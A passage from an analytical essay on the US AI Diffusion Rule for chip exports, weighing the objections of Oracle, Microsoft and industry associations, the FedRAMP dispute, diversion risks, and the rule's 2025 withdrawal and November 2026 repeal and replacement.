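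Chinese models had spread widely by 2026. heise's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* reported Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share: 18% in Ethiopia, 17% in Zimbabwe, 43% in Russia, 49% in Cuba and 56% in Belarus. The last three countries are under American restrictions, which suggests that people turn to Chinese products when they can't easily get American ones. The same may not hold for chips, because Huawei must manufacture every one, while a developer can copy a model at almost no cost.

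SIA's evidence had the same limitation. It cited two newspaper articles to support its claim that foreign cloud providers were expanding in emerging markets. One was about Alibaba offering more AI models and development tools overseas, and the other was about Huawei launching an Arabic language model and a data centre in Egypt. Both companies were competing for cloud customers, but neither headline mentions exports of Chinese AI chips. To expand abroad without an American licence, Chinese cloud companies would have had to use chips they already owned or could rent, or draw on the same limited supply of Chinese chips.

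SIA asked that any future policy rest on a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign products of comparable quality were available in sufficient quantities. Such an assessment would have been a good test of SIA's own warning, but its comments did not include one.

### The telecoms comparison

Smith and Glueck both pointed to Huawei's rise in telecoms equipment as a precedent. Smith told the senators that American and European companies, including Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia, first defined the international standards. He said Huawei then invested in its products, the Chinese government subsidised their sale, and they became the backbone of many countries' networks. Glueck wrote that in Africa the United States had "handed the entire continent's telco business to Huawei".

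Smith saw early signs of the same strategy in AI. He testified that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build local data centres, though he named no country or contract. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) had already quoted him as saying that a country that standardises on China's AI platform "likely will continue to rely on that platform".

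The precedent shows that a subsidised Chinese supplier can overtake established Western companies, and that governments may later find its equipment hard to remove. It doesn't show that American export limits cause this. Feith listed telecoms, solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail among the industries that China came to dominate without comparable American controls. Huawei could deliver telecoms equipment in volume, but it could not yet do so with AI chips.

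Smith's history also fits poorly with his claim that the "fastest first mover" would probably win. In his account, the Western companies moved first and still lost ground to a cheaper competitor. Smith based his claim on network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

Where network effects and switching costs exist in AI chips, they mostly favoured the United States in 2025. Nvidia's customers already had software, trained staff and data centres built around its products. A customer who reached a limit could wait, rent from an approved operator or buy some Chinese chips for simpler work, and most of these choices would have left the existing systems in place. Smith also told the senators that China would struggle to match American private investment.

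His warning applies better to governments building their first national AI systems, because they have less to give up by choosing Huawei. Once their engineers have written software for Ascend chips, switching to Nvidia would mean rewriting much of it and retraining the people who run it.

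## Withdraw the rule or repair it

Oracle, Microsoft and the two trade associations all opposed the country caps, but they asked the government for different things.

| Objector | Action on the rule | Numerical limits | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Withdraw it and publish a proposed rule for comment | Drop them | Objected to them; control very large data centres and dangerous uses instead |
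| Microsoft | Amend it | Drop them, along with Tier 2 | Keep them and fund the Commerce Department to enforce them |
| SIA | Rethink it, using existing country groups | Criticised the caps as a distortion of the market | No detailed proposal |
| ITI | Publish a proposed rule instead of a final one | Opposed the caps | No detailed proposal |

In February 2025 Glueck wrote that BIS should pull the rule "entirely" and that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days. A month earlier he had written that the United States should control two activities abroad, using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and building models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He suggested finding out who ran the very largest data centres and who their customers were, and regulating only those.

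Glueck's threshold was closer to the government's than his tone suggests. He described the dangerous sites as having hundreds of thousands of GPUs. BIS kept the allowances for approved national operators about a year behind the leading clusters, so the early-2026 allowance of about 120,000 H100s roughly matched its estimate of a leading cluster in early 2025. The two sides differed more over how much safety margin to leave below that size than over the size itself. Glueck's plan would also have required information about chips and customers, yet he complained about the twice-yearly reports BIS wanted.

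In Microsoft's February post, Smith asked the new administration to remove the caps and Tier 2 but keep the security standards and the limits on use. He also wanted more money for Commerce to speed up approvals and strengthen enforcement. He repeated the main request to the Senate on 8 May, calling for "eliminating quantitative caps and retaining qualitative standards".

However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was using the caps to persuade buyers to accept the conditions, writing that the country allocations would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for approved status. Without a cap, a Tier 2 company that could get ordinary licences for any number of chips would have had little reason to pay for guards and auditors. Smith's version would have worked only if BIS had made the conditions compulsory for large purchases. BIS would also have had to give up its aim of keeping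 most computing power in the United States and Tier 1, since security conditions govern how a company runs a data centre, not where it builds one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to use the country groups that were already in its regulations and familiar to exporters. It described two of them, A:5 and A:6, as low-risk. These two groups include Poland, Switzerland and India, but also Singapore, which BIS singled out in November 2026 as a diversion risk for AI chips. A list drawn up for exports in general may be a poor guide to where smugglers buy GPUs.

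### Could chips leak from a cloud company?

Glueck called fears of diversion "unfounded". He argued that a cloud provider knows where its chips are because it owns them. Most of these chips are also "on rails", he wrote, meaning that the systems around them limit what else anyone can do with them. He also argued that a site big enough to train a leading model uses too much electricity to hide.

These are good reasons to doubt that Oracle or Microsoft would lose track of 50,000 chips, but they mostly don't apply to the resellers, local operators and front companies that also needed licences under the rule. Glueck's statement that GPU supply chains are "tightly controlled" is hard to reconcile with the estimates of large-scale smuggling into China that Feith cited, although those estimates don't implicate American cloud companies.

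Renting is a bigger problem for his argument, because a Chinese company that rents chips doesn't need to move them. The provider may know who the customer is and be glad of the business, as Oracle presumably was with ByteDance. SIA acknowledged in its comments that companies could get computing power without physical access to chips, and said chipmakers couldn't control this.

Smith accepted that both risks were real. He said the conditions would keep chips away from unsuitable operators and stop adversaries from using advanced AI services, but he did not estimate how much they would reduce diversion. Some conditions, such as a ban on windows in server areas, protected against intruders but not against a dishonest owner. The twice-yearly count of chips at each site and BIS's right to inspect records were more relevant to that risk.

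### The FedRAMP dispute

Glueck's most specific criticism concerned FedRAMP High, the security standard for approved operators. He asked how many data centres around the world complied with it and answered "Zero". His reason was that one of its controls, SA-9(5), requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction. If he was right, no approved operator could have used its status in Tier 2 countries.

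The regulation doesn't support him. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required compliance with NIST 800-53, the government's catalogue of security controls, in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". An assessor had to certify that the arrangements were appropriate for the export conditions. BIS did not require FedRAMP authorisation itself, and requiring a US location would have defeated the purpose of UVEU status.

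Glueck's own January post is also evidence against his February claim. In it, he described the location requirement as applying to the storage of US government data, which a commercial data centre in Warsaw would not normally hold. He later left out that qualification.

He had found a gap in the drafting, though. BIS listed nine additional controls by number but did not say whether operators abroad could ignore SA-9(5), so a cautious assessor might have hesitated to certify a foreign site. BIS could have resolved this with one sentence of guidance, and it had time to do so, because operators did not have to meet the main security requirements until January 2026.

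Glueck's complaint about cost is stronger. Approved operators had to meet the FedRAMP High standard. Oracle had been through that process, and Glueck wrote that even most data centres in the United States did not meet the standard. Operators also needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time, and they had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. These conditions covered their sites in Tier 1 countries too. Glueck did not estimate the total cost.

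### No consultation, and a week to go

The associations objected to the procedure from the start. In December 2024 SIIA, SIA, ITI and two other groups complained that the government was preparing the rule without meaningful consultation. On 13 January the National Foreign Trade Council, SIA, ITI and three other groups told President Biden that issuing such measures at "the 11th hour" would leave the next administration to deal with any mistakes.

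BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. It also described a year of study with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, but did not mention consulting industry. It invited comments on the rule before companies had to comply.

The rule was probably lawful, but the objectors had a good case that BIS had handled it badly. BIS set the comment deadline for 15 May, the same day that companies had to start complying, so it could not have acted on the last comments in time. It also planned to count licensed chips towards the country caps from 13 January, four months before compliance was due. If BIS had consulted earlier, it might well have caught the uncertainty over SA-9(5) and SIA's point about repairs. But the January letter's claim that the new regulations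 called for "immediate compliance" was exaggerated. Companies had 120 days to comply with the diffusion rule, which also gave the Trump administration time to drop it.

In the December letter, the associations also objected to what they understood to be the draft's classification as "not economically significant". They argued that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold, but this comparison is mistaken because the threshold applies to a rule's annual effect on the economy, not to the size of the industry. The rule might easily have met the threshold anyway. A full country cap of chips cost at least $1 billion, so blocking a fifth of that in one year would have been enough.

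BIS called the published rule a "significant regulatory action", a broad category that does not show whether it expected an effect of $200 million. The associations believed that the higher label, for rules with an effect that large, would have required public participation, but the 2018 act exempted the rule from that requirement under either label. The higher label would have required a fuller analysis of costs and benefits. The rule's burden estimate covers paperwork, which BIS expected to grow by 800 submissions.

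### Who stood to gain

Commercial interest explains the split between the two companies fairly well. Oracle appears to have been far over the limit in Malaysia, so it needed the numerical limits removed and had little to gain from keeping the rest of the rule. Microsoft was below the limits almost everywhere and could spread the cost of audits and guards over a larger business, so a rule that dropped the limits but kept such conditions would have suited it very well.

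SIA warned that the UVEU system appeared designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, at the expense of smaller American ones. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis went further and accused Microsoft of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve itself.

The percentage limits favoured larger companies. But BIS also opened national validated end user status to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3, apparently including American ones. An American company with 100,000 H100s could have placed only 7,000 in one Tier 2 country as a UVEU, but about 40,000 as a national validated end user in early 2025. Getting a separate approval for each country would have been a burden, but the national option makes the system look less exclusive than SIA suggested.

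The charge of capture remains unproven. It is harder to establish because it requires evidence that Microsoft influenced the drafting as well as benefited from the result. Microsoft belongs to ITI, which complained that nobody had consulted the industry. Smith also campaigned against the caps and never asked the government to keep the percentage limits that gave large operators an advantage. But the conditions he wanted to keep would have burdened smaller competitors most.

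None of this decides who was right about the rule. Glueck's criticism of the percentages holds whatever Oracle was planning in Malaysia.

### The withdrawal

Sources date the withdrawal to either 12 or 13 May 2025 because Commerce issued two versions of its announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, compares the two versions. The PDF, dated 12 May, refers to a rescission that Commerce had "initiated", while the web page, dated 13 May, uses the word "announced". In both, Commerce told companies that BIS would not enforce the rule.

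According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. The objectors had made all three arguments, and the third resembles Smith's point about Poland. ClickOnDetroit's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. The law firm O'Melveny (2025) also reported that BIS had cited industry concerns.

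The industry's complaints very likely mattered, but these accounts don't show which company or argument made the difference. The similar wording is weak evidence, because the industry and the administration may have influenced each other. SIA's April comments quoted President Trump's own criticism of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so the association was partly repeating the administration's language. The timing doesn't show that Smith's testimony made the difference either. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the announcement followed a week of promises to change the policy, so those promises began at about the time he testified, and perhaps before.

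### Eighteen months without a replacement

Commerce announced the withdrawal Oracle wanted in a press release, but the proposed rule did not follow. Commerce told GAO that the announcement had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. In May 2026 GAO found no sign that Commerce had taken the remaining steps to repeal it. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. This resembles the associations' earlier complaint that the previous administration had skipped normal procedure.

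BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, relaying a Reuters story, described a proposal that would have required investment from foreign companies. An American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early draft. Foreign customers planning data centres no longer faced the caps, but they still faced the uncertainty that Smith had complained about.

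The delay also caused confusion about Chinese buyers. The diffusion rule had rewritten the section containing older licence requirements, so when BIS stopped enforcing the new text, exporters could wonder whether the older requirements still applied. At the end of May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences in the meantime, but Trump administration officials disputed that a gap ever existed.

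Meanwhile, the government made some changes that Smith and other exporters had wanted. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records a $44 million increase in BIS's enforcement budget for 2026 and a request for another $215 million for 2027. In July 2026 BIS also issued a final rule giving the UAE more favourable treatment.

Commerce formally repealed the rule in November 2026, as Gayed (2026) told investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. BIS combined the repeal with new controls, which it announced on 15 November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

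Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS restored the older licence requirements based on its existing country groups, much as SIA had wanted. It also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the requirements in those five countries, but their suppliers must report the sales.

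That exemption is simpler than anything in the diffusion rule and gives American cloud companies of every size an advantage over local ones. Oracle can expand in Malaysia without a 7% limit, but its suppliers may need licences for chips that serve ByteDance. BIS again issued an interim final rule, and this time it took effect the day it was published, 19 November.
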